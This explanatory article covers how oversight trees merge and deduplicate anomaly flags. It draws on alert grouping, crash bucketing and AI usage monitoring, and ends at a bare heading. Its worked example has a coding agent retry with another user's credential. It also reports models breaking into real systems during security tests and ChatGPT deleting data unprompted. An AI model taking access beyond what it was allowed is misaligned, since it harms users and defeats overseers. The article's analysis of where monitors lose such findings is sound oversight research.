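# Merging and deduplicating anomaly flags from parallel reviewers without losing distinct findings

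## What is an anomaly flag, and why do oversight trees merge flags?

An anomaly flag is a reviewer's record of something that looks wrong in a body of evidence. It describes the problem and points to where the reviewer saw it. The reviewer may be a person or an AI model. The evidence may be source code, chat transcripts, AI agent logs or any other material too long for one reader.

Organizations divide such material among many reviewers and have others read the reviewers' reports. This forms a tree in which each reviewer or summarizer is a node. Leaf nodes read the raw evidence, and higher nodes read reports from the nodes below them. Sibling nodes, which report to the same node above, often flag much the same thing, so the node above merges similar flags to shorten the list for the next reader. Merging saves a great deal of reading, but it can also hide a rare and serious finding in a large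 harmless group that it resembles. Most of the evidence about merging comes from related systems (alerting, crash triage, vulnerability triage, AI monitoring), and little comes from direct tests of oversight trees.

Dividing the reading can help a lot on its own. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested how many bugs AI coding agents could find in 20 open-source repositories, counting only bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Agents that audited a whole repository at once found under 1% of them. Splitting the 4,468 files into 740 portions and giving each to a separate agent session raised the share roughly tenfold. The best configuration found 20.8% of the bugs, but it also produced 8,285 findings for somebody to read.

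### The fields of a flag

Each finding in PROBE includes a file and line numbers, a title, a description, a severity, a suggested fix, the surrounding code and the agent's confidence. These fields are enough to find a bug again because a bug has a location in a file. A flag about an agent's conduct needs more, because the same action can be harmless or serious depending on who took it and what permission they had. It usually records the actor, the action, the target, the authorization, the outcome, the severity and a pointer to the evidence.

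A made-up case shows why the extra fields matter. Suppose 100 leaf nodes read 10,000 coding-agent sessions, 100 each. Ten leaves report to each of 10 middle nodes, which report to one top node. The leaves raise 240 flags. Of these, 231 are about agents that met a permission error and tried again, and eight are about agents that skipped a flaky test (one that passes or fails unpredictably). The last is about an agent that met a permission error and retried with a credential from another user's file.

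| Field | What it records | The 231 retry flags | The credential flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who acted | A coding agent | A coding agent |
| Action | What the actor did | Retried after a permission error | Retried after a permission error |
| Target | What the action affected | A protected resource | A protected resource |
| Authorization | The permission behind the action | The agent's own credential | A credential from another user's file |
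| Outcome | What happened next | Some retries failed, some succeeded | The retry succeeded |
| Severity | The reviewer's rating | Low | High |
| Evidence pointer | Where to check | Session and line | Session and line |

"Agent retried after a permission error" accurately describes all 232. The authorization field shows why the last one is serious. If the leaf leaves that field empty, or the middle node does not read it, the only remaining hint is a high severity rating with no reason given.

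### Grouping, merging, deduplication and suppression

Grouping means placing flags together for reading while keeping each as a separate record. For example, a middle node might list its 23 or so retry flags under one heading, each with its own entry. Merging means replacing several flags with one record, such as a single line about retries with a count of 23 sessions. Deduplication means merging only flags that report the same thing, as when two reviewers flag the same moment in the same session. Suppression means withholding a flag from the next layer because of a rule or another flag. For example, a rule that keeps every low-severity retry flag at the middle layer would suppress all 231 of those flags.

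The merge key is the set of fields that must match before two flags are combined. If the key is the action alone, the credential flag joins the 231, but adding authorization to the key keeps it out. The members of a group or merged record are the original flags in it. Its representative, either one chosen member or a written summary, stands for all of them in the next layer. A provenance link points from the merged record back to a member and its evidence. A flag is recoverable if a reader can get from the merged record to the flag's full original content.

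Real systems often mix these operations in a single step. The AI paper-review system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) collects comments on a paper and gives them to a language model to consolidate. When two issues concern the same underlying problem, the model is instructed to "keep the better-explained one", which is deduplication with a member as representative. It is also instructed to merge closely related issues and to drop any that object to standard conventions or well-known results, which is suppression. The prompt does not require a record of what the model dropped, so someone who reads only the consolidated list cannot tell whether a missing comment was removed as a duplicate or because it objected to a convention or well-known result.

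The merge instruction in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) is stricter. A model must turn a list of proposed issues into 3 to 15 shared ones and account for every proposed issue. For each shared issue, it must give the IDs of the proposed issues it kept or merged, the IDs of supporting examples, and a reason for the merge. The model can still give a wrong ID or a poor reason, but another program can check that no proposed issue is missing.

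### Two systems that summarize in layers

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a two-layer system that Anthropic built to monitor how people used Claude's ability to operate a computer, launched in October 2024. In the lower layer, a language model reads one interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides its input), and writes an interaction summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used. In the upper layer, a model reads many of these summaries together, typically all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down the kinds of use and analyzes potential harms. The instructions define tiers of harm with examples, and the assigned tier helps determine what people review. The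 instructions also require the model to report overtly harmful use outside the listed types, which is how it caught attempts to buy explosive precursors.

This system summarizes every interaction, harmless or not, whereas the leaves in the made-up case report only what looks wrong. In both, the upper layer condenses many reports into a short one.

The usage summary cites representative interactions as provenance, but only ones that the model picked. A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the summary first and, if they agree that it points to a possible violation, reads the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model that wrote the summary also chose the citations, but the reviewer draws it only after the summary has raised suspicion. If the summary omits the one bad session among a user's three hundred, the reviewer has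 no reason to read any of the prompts.

The published quality figures don't show how often that happens. Staff compared interaction summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for a decision about harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures cover only the lower layer, and Sumers and colleagues call the quality of usage summaries "harder to measure". They found usage summaries highly reliable as indicators of usage patterns and scored the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments, but they give no percentages for either. A usage summary can also describe a user's pattern correctly but leave out the one session that doesn't fit it.

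OpenAI's system diagnoses problems before clustering them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. For each problem, the judge explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7, so its diagnosis serves as an anomaly flag. In one case, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. Without checking with the user first or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows.

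AI models then cluster and summarize these diagnoses into themes. Sheahan checked the themes against differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users and release notes had already described, and found that they matched. This is decent evidence that the clusters capture common problems, but hardly any evidence that they capture rare ones, since a single odd diagnosis could disappear into a large cluster without changing any of those comparisons. A separate test scored the judges on detection and severity, which also come before the clustering step. At both companies, the published measurements are strongest for the layer that reads the evidence and weakest for the layer that combines the reports.

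### What merging is for

The most obvious reason to merge flags is to save reading time. Paina and colleagues ran one model ten times over the same repositories and collected 27,737 findings. Merging duplicates reduced these by 73%, to 7,472. To find the duplicates, a language model judged 180,287 pairs of findings at a cost of $1,007, or about five cents per duplicate removed.

Larger searches produce lists that no staff could read. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, after discovering that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those, so the company had Claude read them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or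 worse severity. The count of four depends on merging, because one of the incidents consists of four separate runs that attacked the same target.

Much shorter lists can overwhelm human reviewers too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes automated checks on its training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. Each flag needed a human decision, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic does not attribute those mistakes to overload, but a long list of similar items is unlikely to help.

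Oversight trees also merge flags because some problems show only when a reader sees many cases together. A click on a web page may be part of a routine site test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Sumers and colleagues built their upper layer partly to tell such cases apart. Site-reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, group their alerts for similar reasons.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) gives an example from agents in production. The Taxi system divides the logs of agent runs into steps and computes an embedding for each step, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It then clusters the steps, and in the simplest version a language model names each cluster from a small sample. One cluster consisted of near-identical authentication failures involving the same external service. A single revoked API credential, the key a program uses to identify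 itself to a service, was causing failures across many unrelated runs. Engineers who met those failures one at a time might have investigated each one and found a separate way around it.

Dar calls this and the other production cases anecdotal, and they come from users of the system, so they show that clustering can reveal a shared cause but not how often it does. Taxi keeps the full text of every step in a database that engineers can search, so its clusters are groups in the sense used here, and the engineers found the revoked credential without replacing any record. The need to see patterns therefore supports grouping records, but only the need to save reading time gives a node a reason to send one record upward in place of many, and even then the originals can stay in storage.

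### False merges and missed merges

A node that combines flags can make a false merge, which joins flags about different problems, or a missed merge, which leaves flags about the same problem separate. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same two errors in another task, where a language model sorts answers by meaning. Splitting one answer across clusters makes the answers look more varied than they are, and putting different answers in one cluster hides real disagreement.

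Which error a merge makes depends on what counts as one problem. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) gives a usable rule for criticisms of a paper: "Sharing a topic is not enough", and two different defects of the same kind are different issues. By that rule, the credential flag should not be merged with the other 231, because although all 232 are about retries, it is the only one about an agent using another person's access.

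Suppose the middle node combines them anyway. The top node receives two lines, one about retries in 232 sessions and one about skipped tests in 8. The correct list has three lines, with 231 sessions on the first. The false merge has raised the retry count by less than half a percent, and the reader has nothing to compare it with. Provenance links help only a reader who follows the right one, and someone who opens ten of the 232 members at random has about a 4% chance of finding the credential flag. With a missed merge, the top node might receive ten slightly different lines about retries, one from each middle node. Reading them is tedious, but the duplicates are easy to see because they appear together.

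Hospital records have the same asymmetry. AHIMA, an association of health-records professionals, gives an illustrative scenario in which Anne Anderson's positive COVID-19 result ends up in Ann Andersen's record. Anne knows that her provider should have the result, so when she hears nothing, she concludes that she is not infected and keeps working. According to Health IT Answers' *Overlays*, a trade article that draws on a consultancy's own projects, such a mixture of two patients' data often goes unnoticed until it leads to an adverse event, a privacy violation or a billing error.

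Missed merges can also be hard to notice. If reports of one problem use different words, or go to people who never compare notes, each looks like a small isolated fault, as the failures from the revoked credential would have. But a missed merge leaves every flag on the list, so a later reader can still put them together. After a false merge, the credential flag is recoverable only if the middle node kept it, and even then somebody has to open a record that looks harmless.

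## How do site-reliability engineers group alerts?

Ben Treynor Sloss, a Google vice president, told Murphy in *In Conversation* that site-reliability engineering is "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations function". Much of the work is automatic monitoring. A program measures things such as error rates and raises a flag, called an alert, when a measurement meets a condition that an engineer wrote in advance. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined more than 200 systems at a large internet company and found that over 70% of them averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. Engineers call a flood like this an alert storm. Some of the systems raised tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure.

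Alertmanager, part of the open-source monitoring system Prometheus, turns alerts into emails, chat messages and pages (urgent calls to the engineer on duty). Ideally, an engineer would receive exactly one notification per incident, though O'Reilly's *Alertmanager* calls this "a stretch". Google's *Practical Alerting* describes an older tool of the same name, internal to Google, that does much the same jobs.

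### Labels and deduplication

Every alert has labels, which are short pairs such as "cluster: A", and annotations, which hold free text such as a summary. Labels identify the alert and annotations only add information, according to Prometheus' *Alerts API*.

The standard example in Prometheus' *Alertmanager* is a network partition, a fault that cuts one part of a network off from another. Half the instances (running copies) of a service lose contact with their database, and a rule raises one alert for each affected instance. Suppose the service has 400 instances in cluster A, so 200 alerts arrive. Around the same time, a disk in one of the database's servers starts to fail for an unrelated reason.

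| Label | The 200 connection alerts | The disk alert |
|---|---|---|
| alertname | DatabaseUnreachable | DatabaseDiskFailing |
| cluster | A | A |
| service | checkout | checkout |
| severity | warning | critical |
| instance | A different host in each | db-2 |

Alertmanager first removes repeats. Monitoring servers resend an alert while it is active, usually every 30 seconds to three minutes, and many organizations run two servers in case one fails. Alertmanager treats two alerts as the same only if all their labels match. The 200 connection alerts stay separate because each names a different instance.

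Prometheus' *Sending alerts* explains that deduplication keeps only the most recently received annotations, so earlier text is lost. This hardly matters for alerts, since the same rule generates the text each time. It would matter for reviewers' flags, because two reviewers can describe different things under identical labels, and only the later description would be kept.

Matching on every label tends to produce missed merges. Suzuki (2019), in *Alertmanager is not deduplicated*, describes two monitoring servers that were identical except for a label identifying the server that sent the alert. Suzuki expected one notification per problem and received two. Brian Brazil, a Prometheus developer, replied that deduplication uses all the labels and that a separate setting controls grouping. Robust Perception's *Don't put the value in alert labels* describes a worse case, in which an engineer puts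 the current measurement in a label. The measurement keeps changing, so each check seems to produce a new alert. If the rule requires the same alert to last five minutes, the alert will probably never fire.

A rule that adds up figures from many machines can hide a distinct problem before any alert exists. In Google's worked example, a datacenter has five web servers and errors make up 15% of its requests. One server produces two-thirds of those errors. The rule that adds up the errors drops the instance label, so an alert on the total could not name that server. No alert fires in this example, because the alerting rule also requires more than one error per second and the total is 0.6. Engineers can still look up the figures for each server, but no alert prompts them to.

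### Grouping with group_by

The group_by setting is a merge key that lists the labels that must match for alerts to share a notification. With cluster and alertname as the key, the 200 connection alerts produce one notification and the disk alert produces another. The message that Alertmanager sends to other programs has a header with the labels that all alerts in the group share, and a list of the alerts, each with its own labels, annotations, start time and source link. The engineer gets one page and can still see which 200 instances lost the database.

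Changing the key changes where the disk alert goes:

| Labels in group_by | Notifications | Where the disk alert appears |
|---|---|---|
| cluster, alertname | 2 | In its own notification |
| cluster, service, severity | 2 | In its own notification |
| cluster, service | 1 | With the 200 connection alerts |
| cluster | 1 | With the 200 connection alerts |
| Every label | 201 | In its own notification, among 200 others |

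Alertmanager does not check whether the alerts in a group share a cause. In the third and fourth rows, the disk alert is one entry in a list of 201, and an engineer who has already found the network fault may well assume that it explains the whole list. One clue is that the alert name and severity disappear from the header when the disk alert joins, because the group's members no longer share them. Even the grouping in the first row would not separate an instance that lost the database for a different reason, such as an expired password, because its alert would have the same name as the others.

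The software company GitLab chose to group alerts by service. In the proposal, *feat*, engineers explained that several alerts about one service had paged the on-call engineer within seconds, which was stressful and made it unclear which alert to act on. The new notification names the service and lists the alerts that fired. This is a reasonable tradeoff as long as the engineer reads the list.

A broad grouping key can also delay notification of a new alert. By default, Alertmanager waits 30 seconds before sending the first notification for a new group, so that related alerts can arrive. It then checks the group for changes every five minutes and repeats an unchanged notification after four hours. Suppose the first connection alert arrives at 12:00:00 and the disk alert at 12:01:00. The disk alert reaches the engineer at 12:01:30 if it has its own group, but not until 12:05:30 if it joins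 the existing one.

Alertmanager also sends nothing about an alert that ends during the first wait of 30 seconds, according to Prometheus' *Configuration*. This rule is meant to suppress alerts that switch on and off repeatedly, but it also hides a real fault that lasts 20 seconds.

### Inhibition and silences

Grouping by itself keeps every alert. Inhibition and silencing suppress the notification but leave the alert active in Alertmanager. An engineer can still find a muted alert there, but no notification will prompt them to look for it.

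An inhibition rule mutes certain alerts while another specified alert is active. For example, an alert that a whole cluster is unreachable can mute every other alert about that cluster. This makes sense for the 200 connection alerts, which the larger fault probably explains. But the same rule would mute the disk alert too, because it compares labels and has no information about causes.

Missing labels can make an inhibition rule mute more alerts than intended. The rule usually names labels that must be equal in both alerts, and Alertmanager treats a missing label as an empty one. If both alerts lack the cluster label, Alertmanager treats their clusters as equal and applies the rule. A rule meant to work within one cluster at a time could then mute an alert from a different cluster. An oversight tree that compared flags this way would treat two blank authorization fields as a match, though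 a blank field doesn't show what permission the agent had.

A silence mutes all alerts with certain labels for a set time, typically while somebody works on a known problem. GitLab's change made its silence button apply to all of a service's firing alerts instead of just one. An engineer who used it to silence the connection alerts would also silence the disk alert. Grafana's *Best practices for alert groups* describes a similar effect in the company's incident-response tool, IRM, where new alerts keep joining a silenced group without notifying anyone. A "silence forever" option keeps the group silenced until somebody reverses it, so Grafana advises using time limits and reviewing silenced groups periodically.

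Unlike these two mechanisms, Alertmanager's optional limit on active alerts per name discards whole records. With a limit of 100, Alertmanager would accept the first 100 connection alerts and drop new ones until some of those expired. It counts the alerts it drops, but you can't tell from the count whether any of them had a different cause.

### What reaches the engineer

Even if Alertmanager keeps every alert in a group, the engineer may receive only some of them. By default, a message to another program includes all the alerts in the group. An operator can cap that number, and the message then includes only a count of the omitted alerts, without identifying them.

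Some receiving services also limit message size. The incident-management service incident.io accepts up to 512 KB per message. According to the Prometheus documentation, the integration drops every alert except the first when a message exceeds that limit. A group of 201 would reach it at about 2.5 KB per alert, and only the alert that happened to come first would remain. OpsGenie limits the main alert text to 130 characters. By default, later notifications about the same group do not change that text or the description, and appear only in an activity log. If the disk alert joined the group after the first notification, an engineer reading the OpsGenie alert would still see the original text about the network.

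Chat programs also cut lists short. In *Grafana grouped Alerts notification getting truncated due to message chars limit*, a user reports that Webex and Slack truncate messages at perhaps 4,000 characters. The user wanted to split 13 alerts across four shorter messages, but another user could find no setting for that. At 4,000 characters, a message about 200 alerts has room for only 20 characters per alert, barely enough for a host name.

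Grafana IRM loses detail differently, because it processes only the top-level fields of an Alertmanager message and does not parse the individual alerts. The shared labels in those fields include severity only if every alert in the group has the same severity. If a route pages someone when the shared severity is "critical", the disk alert would trigger it on its own, but not in a group with 200 warnings. Responders also acknowledge or resolve a group as a whole, so one click marks the disk alert as handled along with the warnings.

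### Learned filters and AlertGuardian

Alertmanager depends on rules that people write and maintain. At the company that Yu and colleagues studied, engineers had accumulated more than 200,000 alert rules, many of which overlapped. AlertGuardian adds a learned filter, a language model that writes summaries, and AI agents that propose better rules.

The filter divides time into one-minute windows and adds an artificial alert that fires in every window. A model learns which alerts tend to occur together, and the filter discards any alert that scores at least 0.7 for similarity to the artificial one. This treats alerts that fire constantly, whether or not anything has failed, as noise. It preserves rare alerts better than most grouping methods do, because a rare alert shares few windows with the artificial one. The filter is more likely to discard alerts about a real fault that has lasted for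 days.

Before training, the system replaces identifiers, such as the ID of a pod (a small unit of running software), with a generic placeholder, so the filter can't distinguish two alerts that differ only in the pod. This could hide a pod with an unusual problem. But although an ID can be essential for locating a problem, it didn't help the filter decide whether there was one. With the IDs left in, the reduction in alerts fell from 95.1% to 90.2% on one dataset, and the filter became less accurate at keeping critical alerts.

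Yu and colleagues tested AlertGuardian on four datasets from gaming, office, media and education services. Each covers nine days, and together they contain about 10.7 million alerts and 618 incidents. The researchers trained the model on the first six days and tested it on the last three. It removed 93.8% to 95.5% of the alerts, compared with 89% to 91% for an older clustering method and about 84% to 85% for keeping only the most severe alerts.

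It is harder to tell how many of the removed alerts mattered. On a gaming platform with tens of millions of users, the filter cut 300,000 alerts a day to about 15,000, with an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts. F1 combines precision (the share of kept alerts that are critical) with recall (the share of critical alerts that the filter keeps):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

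An F1 score of 0.92 is compatible with any recall from about 85% to 100%. In the worst case, all 15,000 kept alerts are critical and the filter has discarded about 2,600 other critical alerts. Many of those might be repeats, since one failure usually sets off several alerts. The number of incidents that lost all their alerts would better show the risk of losing distinct findings, but an F1 score over alerts doesn't measure that. The definition of "critical" also comes from engineers' incident reports, so an alert about a fault that nobody noticed counts as noise.

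Scoring can accidentally leave out faults that raise no alarm. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) introduces a program that generates artificial alarm storms in telecom networks and records the true cause of each fault. Until October 2026, its scoring scripts dropped any incident that raised no alarm, so they scored 38 trials instead of 40. They now count such an incident as a miss for every method.

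The older methods in the AlertGuardian comparison come closer to merging. One clusters similar alerts and keeps only those at the cluster centers. Another suppresses an alert if a similar one arrived less than a minute earlier. Yu and colleagues report that both have high precision but low recall, because they discard some critical alerts. The low recall suggests a risk in keeping one representative, but it doesn't measure how often the methods merge alerts about different failures. If ten critical alerts come from the same failure and a method keeps one, the merge is correct, but recall for those alerts is only 10%.

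After filtering, AlertGuardian's language model reads each minute's remaining alerts together with relevant company documents. If it decides that no engineer needs to act, the system sends nothing. Otherwise, it writes a summary of the likely cause and lists up to five alerts, though more than a dozen may remain after filtering. On the one dataset tested, the model was correct about whether an engineer needed to act 98.5% of the time. At one decision a minute, a 1.5% error rate would mean about 22 errors a day, and the accuracy figure does not show how many of those would be missed failures.

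But the benefits look large. On the gaming platform, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

Engineers accepted 158 of 194 suggestions from AI agents to combine redundant rules (81%), but only 111 of 385 suggestions to replace rules for merely similar alerts with one broader rule (29%). Each proposal had already passed a simulation on past alerts, which required the new rule to keep every critical one, so engineers clearly wanted more assurance than that test could give them. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower acceptance rate partly to the risk of overgeneralizing. They don't break the rejections down by reason, so the 71% rejection rate is not the share of bad merges.

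### Alerts that should stay separate

Some alerts share a name but need separate investigations. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes an alert at Adobe that fires every minute while a web page contains badly formatted content. Each firing can involve different content with a different error, so diagnosing one does not explain the next. Grouping these alerts by name would put them in one notification, and an engineer might fix the first error and assume the problem is solved.

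Adobe instead used AI agents to investigate every alert. Over 12 weeks, one alert fired 72 times, and the agents produced an initial diagnosis within five minutes in 91.6% of those cases. Engineers working by hand had done so in 61.1% of the previous 72. The average time to a diagnosis fell from 13.3 minutes to 1.8. If machines can read each flag this quickly, an organization can merge flags after diagnosis, when the reports contain more of the details that distinguish one problem from another. However, 72 alerts in 12 weeks is a far smaller load than 288,000 a day.

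*BSODiag* (2025), a system for diagnosing outages that affect many cloud servers at once, aggregates alerts into a separate time series for each type of failure on each device, because repeated reports of the same failures can hide critical ones. A rare type keeps its own series however many common alerts there are. Aggregation discards the wording of the alerts, and if an alert contains no number, the series records only that this type of failure occurred in that period.

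### What carries over to written flags

An oversight tree could adopt much of Alertmanager's design. In the made-up case of the coding agents, a middle node could group its retry flags under one heading and still send each one upward with its own fields and evidence pointer. It could use a strict key to remove duplicates and a looser one to group the remaining flags. If the heading showed only values shared by every flag, "the agent's own credential" would disappear once the credential flag joined, which would indicate to the top node that the group was mixed. This works only if the leaf filled in the authorization field and the middle node treats a blank as unknown, not as a match.

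Exact matching is harder to apply to reviewers' flags. An engineer writes an alert rule once, and every alert from it has exactly the same name, but reviewers describe problems in their own words. One might report that an agent "used a token from another user's folder", and another that an agent "got past the access error with borrowed credentials". The two flags may describe the same problem, but they have no label in common.

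A tree can require its leaves to choose each value from a fixed list so that the node above can match them. The leaves then have to make the difficult judgment, and two reviewers may choose different values for the same conduct. The list also has to be written before the problems appear. Google's chapter describes the same limit in monitoring that relies on a system's internal measurements: "You can only alert on the failures that you expected." Reviewers read the evidence partly to find problems that nobody expected. A fixed list can only label those problems "other", and a node that grouped by that value would put them all in the same group.

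## When are two flags reports of the same problem?

Two flags can match in at least four senses. They may describe the same event, as when two reviewers notice the same retry in the same session. They may describe different events with the same symptom, meaning that the same kind of thing visibly went wrong. The events may have the same cause, or one fix may resolve them both. A middle node with the instruction to merge flags about "the same problem" could apply any of these tests, and they sort the 240 made-up flags about coding agents very differently:

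| Test | Two flags match if | Lines for the 240 flags | Where the credential flag goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same event | They describe the same moment in the same session | 240 | On its own line, among 239 others |
| Same symptom | The same kind of thing visibly went wrong | 2 | With the 231 retry flags |
| Same cause | The same underlying fault produced both | 3 or more | Usually on its own line |
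| Same fix | One change would resolve both | 3 or more | Usually on its own line |

The same-event test keeps the credential flag separate but doesn't shorten the list, because each leaf read different sessions. The same-symptom test produces a very short list but loses the credential flag. Only the tests of cause and fix give a fairly short list with the credential flag on its own line, and only if the node applies them to the right thing. Suppose an expired access rule caused all 232 permission errors. A node that looks for the cause of the errors will put all 232 flags together. It will separate the credential flag if it looks instead for the cause of the agents' conduct, because an expired rule doesn't explain why an agent took a credential from another user's file. The fix test has the same problem, since a ban on retrying after any permission error would stop both kinds of retry but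 leave the other user's credential readable.

### Windows Error Reporting

The best measurements of these choices come from crash triage, the sorting of software crash reports. Developers eventually fix many of the bugs, and researchers can then check which crashes each fix stopped.

Microsoft has sorted crashes this way since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, which by then had collected billions of reports from about a billion computers. The paper distinguishes an error, a single event, from a bug, a cause in the program's code. The system sorts error reports into buckets. Ideally, each bucket would hold all the reports of one bug and no others, but Glerum and colleagues know of no algorithm that achieves this, so the system relies on rules of thumb.

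The sorting has two stages. When a program crashes, the user's computer makes a label from details such as the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction. In over 90% of cases Microsoft already has enough data about that error, and the computer sends nothing more. Otherwise it can send a small extract of its memory, and a server applies about 500 more rules to it. The most important of these examine the call stack, the list of functions that were in progress at the crash. They give each function a priority from 0 to 5 according to how likely it is to have caused the crash. A function that only copies memory gets 0, because the fault is in whatever called it.

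Glerum and colleagues divide their rules into expanding heuristics, which create more buckets to keep different bugs apart, and condensing heuristics, which create fewer to keep reports of the same bug together. Including the position of the failing instruction is an expanding heuristic, and it alone accounts for about 68% of the buckets. Replacing that position with the function's name is a condensing heuristic, since a single bug can crash a function at several points. An oversight tree needs both kinds. For example, adding authorization to the merge key is expanding, and treating "borrowed credentials" and "another user's token" as the same value is condensing.

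Different bugs look alike when their reports lack the information needed to tell them apart, as different alerts do when labels are missing. Newer versions of Windows could trace a frozen program to the part that was blocking it. Windows XP could not, so all XP freezes in the same version of a program went into one bucket.

In a pre-release version of Office 2010, the system had apparently put between 18% and 37% of each program's error reports in the wrong bucket. Some were in a second bucket for a bug that already had one. Each of the others was alone in its bucket, and Glerum and colleagues assumed that these were also missorted because, in their experience, "real bugs are always encountered more than once". That assumption is more reasonable for a billion computers than for this version, which only 9,000 people had installed. An oversight tree that made the same assumption would treat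 the credential flag, the only one of its kind in 10,000 sessions, as missorted and look for a larger group to put it in.

False merges seemed much rarer. When Microsoft improved its rules and applied them to old crashes of the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), fewer than 4% of any month's crashes changed buckets. That figure includes only the mistakes that the newer rules could detect. Glerum and colleagues also expected false merges to correct themselves, because after developers fixed one bug in a bucket, reports of the other would keep arriving. But an agent's single use of someone else's credential produces no further reports, so fixing the retry problem would not reveal it.

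By 2021, Microsoft's hand-written rules filled more than 200,000 lines of code, about twice as many as in 2009. In *DeepAnalyze*, Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2021) examined 362,000 call stacks and found that the system blamed the top function in only 67% of them. It blamed some functions in one crash but not in another, depending on the surrounding functions in the stack. These figures describe the rules' judgments, so they don't measure how often the rules identified the true cause. Shetty and colleagues also explain that Microsoft creates a bug report only after a bucket passes a certain number of crashes, so a correctly sorted bucket with one crash report could wait indefinitely for a bug report.

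### Stack hashing and the cxxfilt experiment

Stack hashing is a simpler way to sort crashes. A program converts the top few functions on the call stack, often three to five, into a short code called a hash, and treats crashes with the same hash as the same bug. This is a same-symptom test, because it compares where the crashes happened, not why.

The result depends on how many functions go into the hash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a function called format damages some text and passes it to prepare, which passes it to output, where the program crashes. Two other functions, f and g, can each call format. Hashing the top three functions correctly groups all these crashes together. Hashing the top five includes f or g, so it splits one bug into two. Hashing the top two includes only output and prepare, so it would also group in crashes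 from any other faulty function that calls prepare.

Klees and colleagues then measured both errors on cxxfilt, a real program that makes the encoded function names in compiled C++ programs readable. Using fuzzers, tools that feed a program randomly altered inputs, they collected 57,142 inputs that made cxxfilt crash. To find out which crashes shared a bug, they in effect applied the same-fix test years after the fact. They built 812 later versions of the program and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped crashing the program at a particular version, they attributed the crash to the bug fixed in that version. They also read each change to check that it fixed only one bug, and split one change into five.

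The fixes revealed nine bugs. One common rule, which compares the routes that inputs take through the code, had counted all 57,142 inputs as unique. Hashes of the top three functions did much better, but there were still about 66 times as many hashes as bugs:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Hashes | Hashes that also matched other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
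| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The missed merges are obvious in the row for bug B, which would have looked like 362 separate bugs. The false merges were fewer but more damaging. About 16% of all hashes matched more than one bug, but the rate varied widely. Only 5% of bug B's hashes also matched crashes from other bugs, while 14 of bug F's 15 hashes did, as did both of bug G's. A developer who kept one crash per hash could have lost bug G completely. Klees and colleagues found five cases in which a bug's only crash shared its hash with another bug, so deduplication would have discarded the only evidence of that bug.

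Bugs were at risk when they crashed in the same place as another bug. Rarity alone did not put them at risk, since bug I had only ten crashing inputs and none of its hashes matched another bug's. This evidence comes from one small program in 2018, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs would show the same pattern.

### Two bugs with one call stack

Longer hashes cannot always separate two bugs. Joshy and Le (2022), in *FuzzerAid*, show this with a program of about 20 lines. Its first bug releases a piece of memory and then tries to read it. Its second bug tries to read memory through a pointer that the program never set. Both crash in a function called trigger:

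| Crash | Mistake | Functions in progress, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| First bug, first route | Memory already released | main, foo, bug, trigger |
| First bug, second route | Memory already released | main, bar, bug, trigger |
| Second bug | Pointer never set | main, foo, bug, trigger |

If a hash uses the names of the top one or two functions, all three crashes match. If it uses three or four, the second bug's crash matches one of the first bug's crashes, and the first bug's other crash matches neither. No length gives the right answer, because the names show only which functions were in progress, not whether the program had released the memory or had never set the pointer. A merge key such as "retried after a permission error" has the same weakness, because the choice of credential came before the retry.

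Joshy and Le's tool tests whether crashes share a cause. It takes one crash and removes every line of the program that the crash doesn't need, leaving a tiny program called a fault signature. It then runs the other crashing inputs on this program. An input that reproduces the failure joins the group, and one that doesn't gets its own fault signature. Finally, the tool combines very similar signatures. On 3,020 crashes from 15 known bugs, it grouped 99.1% correctly and put none in a group for the wrong bug. It produced fewer than 20 groups, compared with 40 for the next best method.

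This is a strong result, but it depends on reproducing the failure by rerunning the program. An oversight tree can seldom reproduce a failure from an agent's session, because the agent may act differently the second time and the files it used may have changed.

### Kernel crashes in 2026

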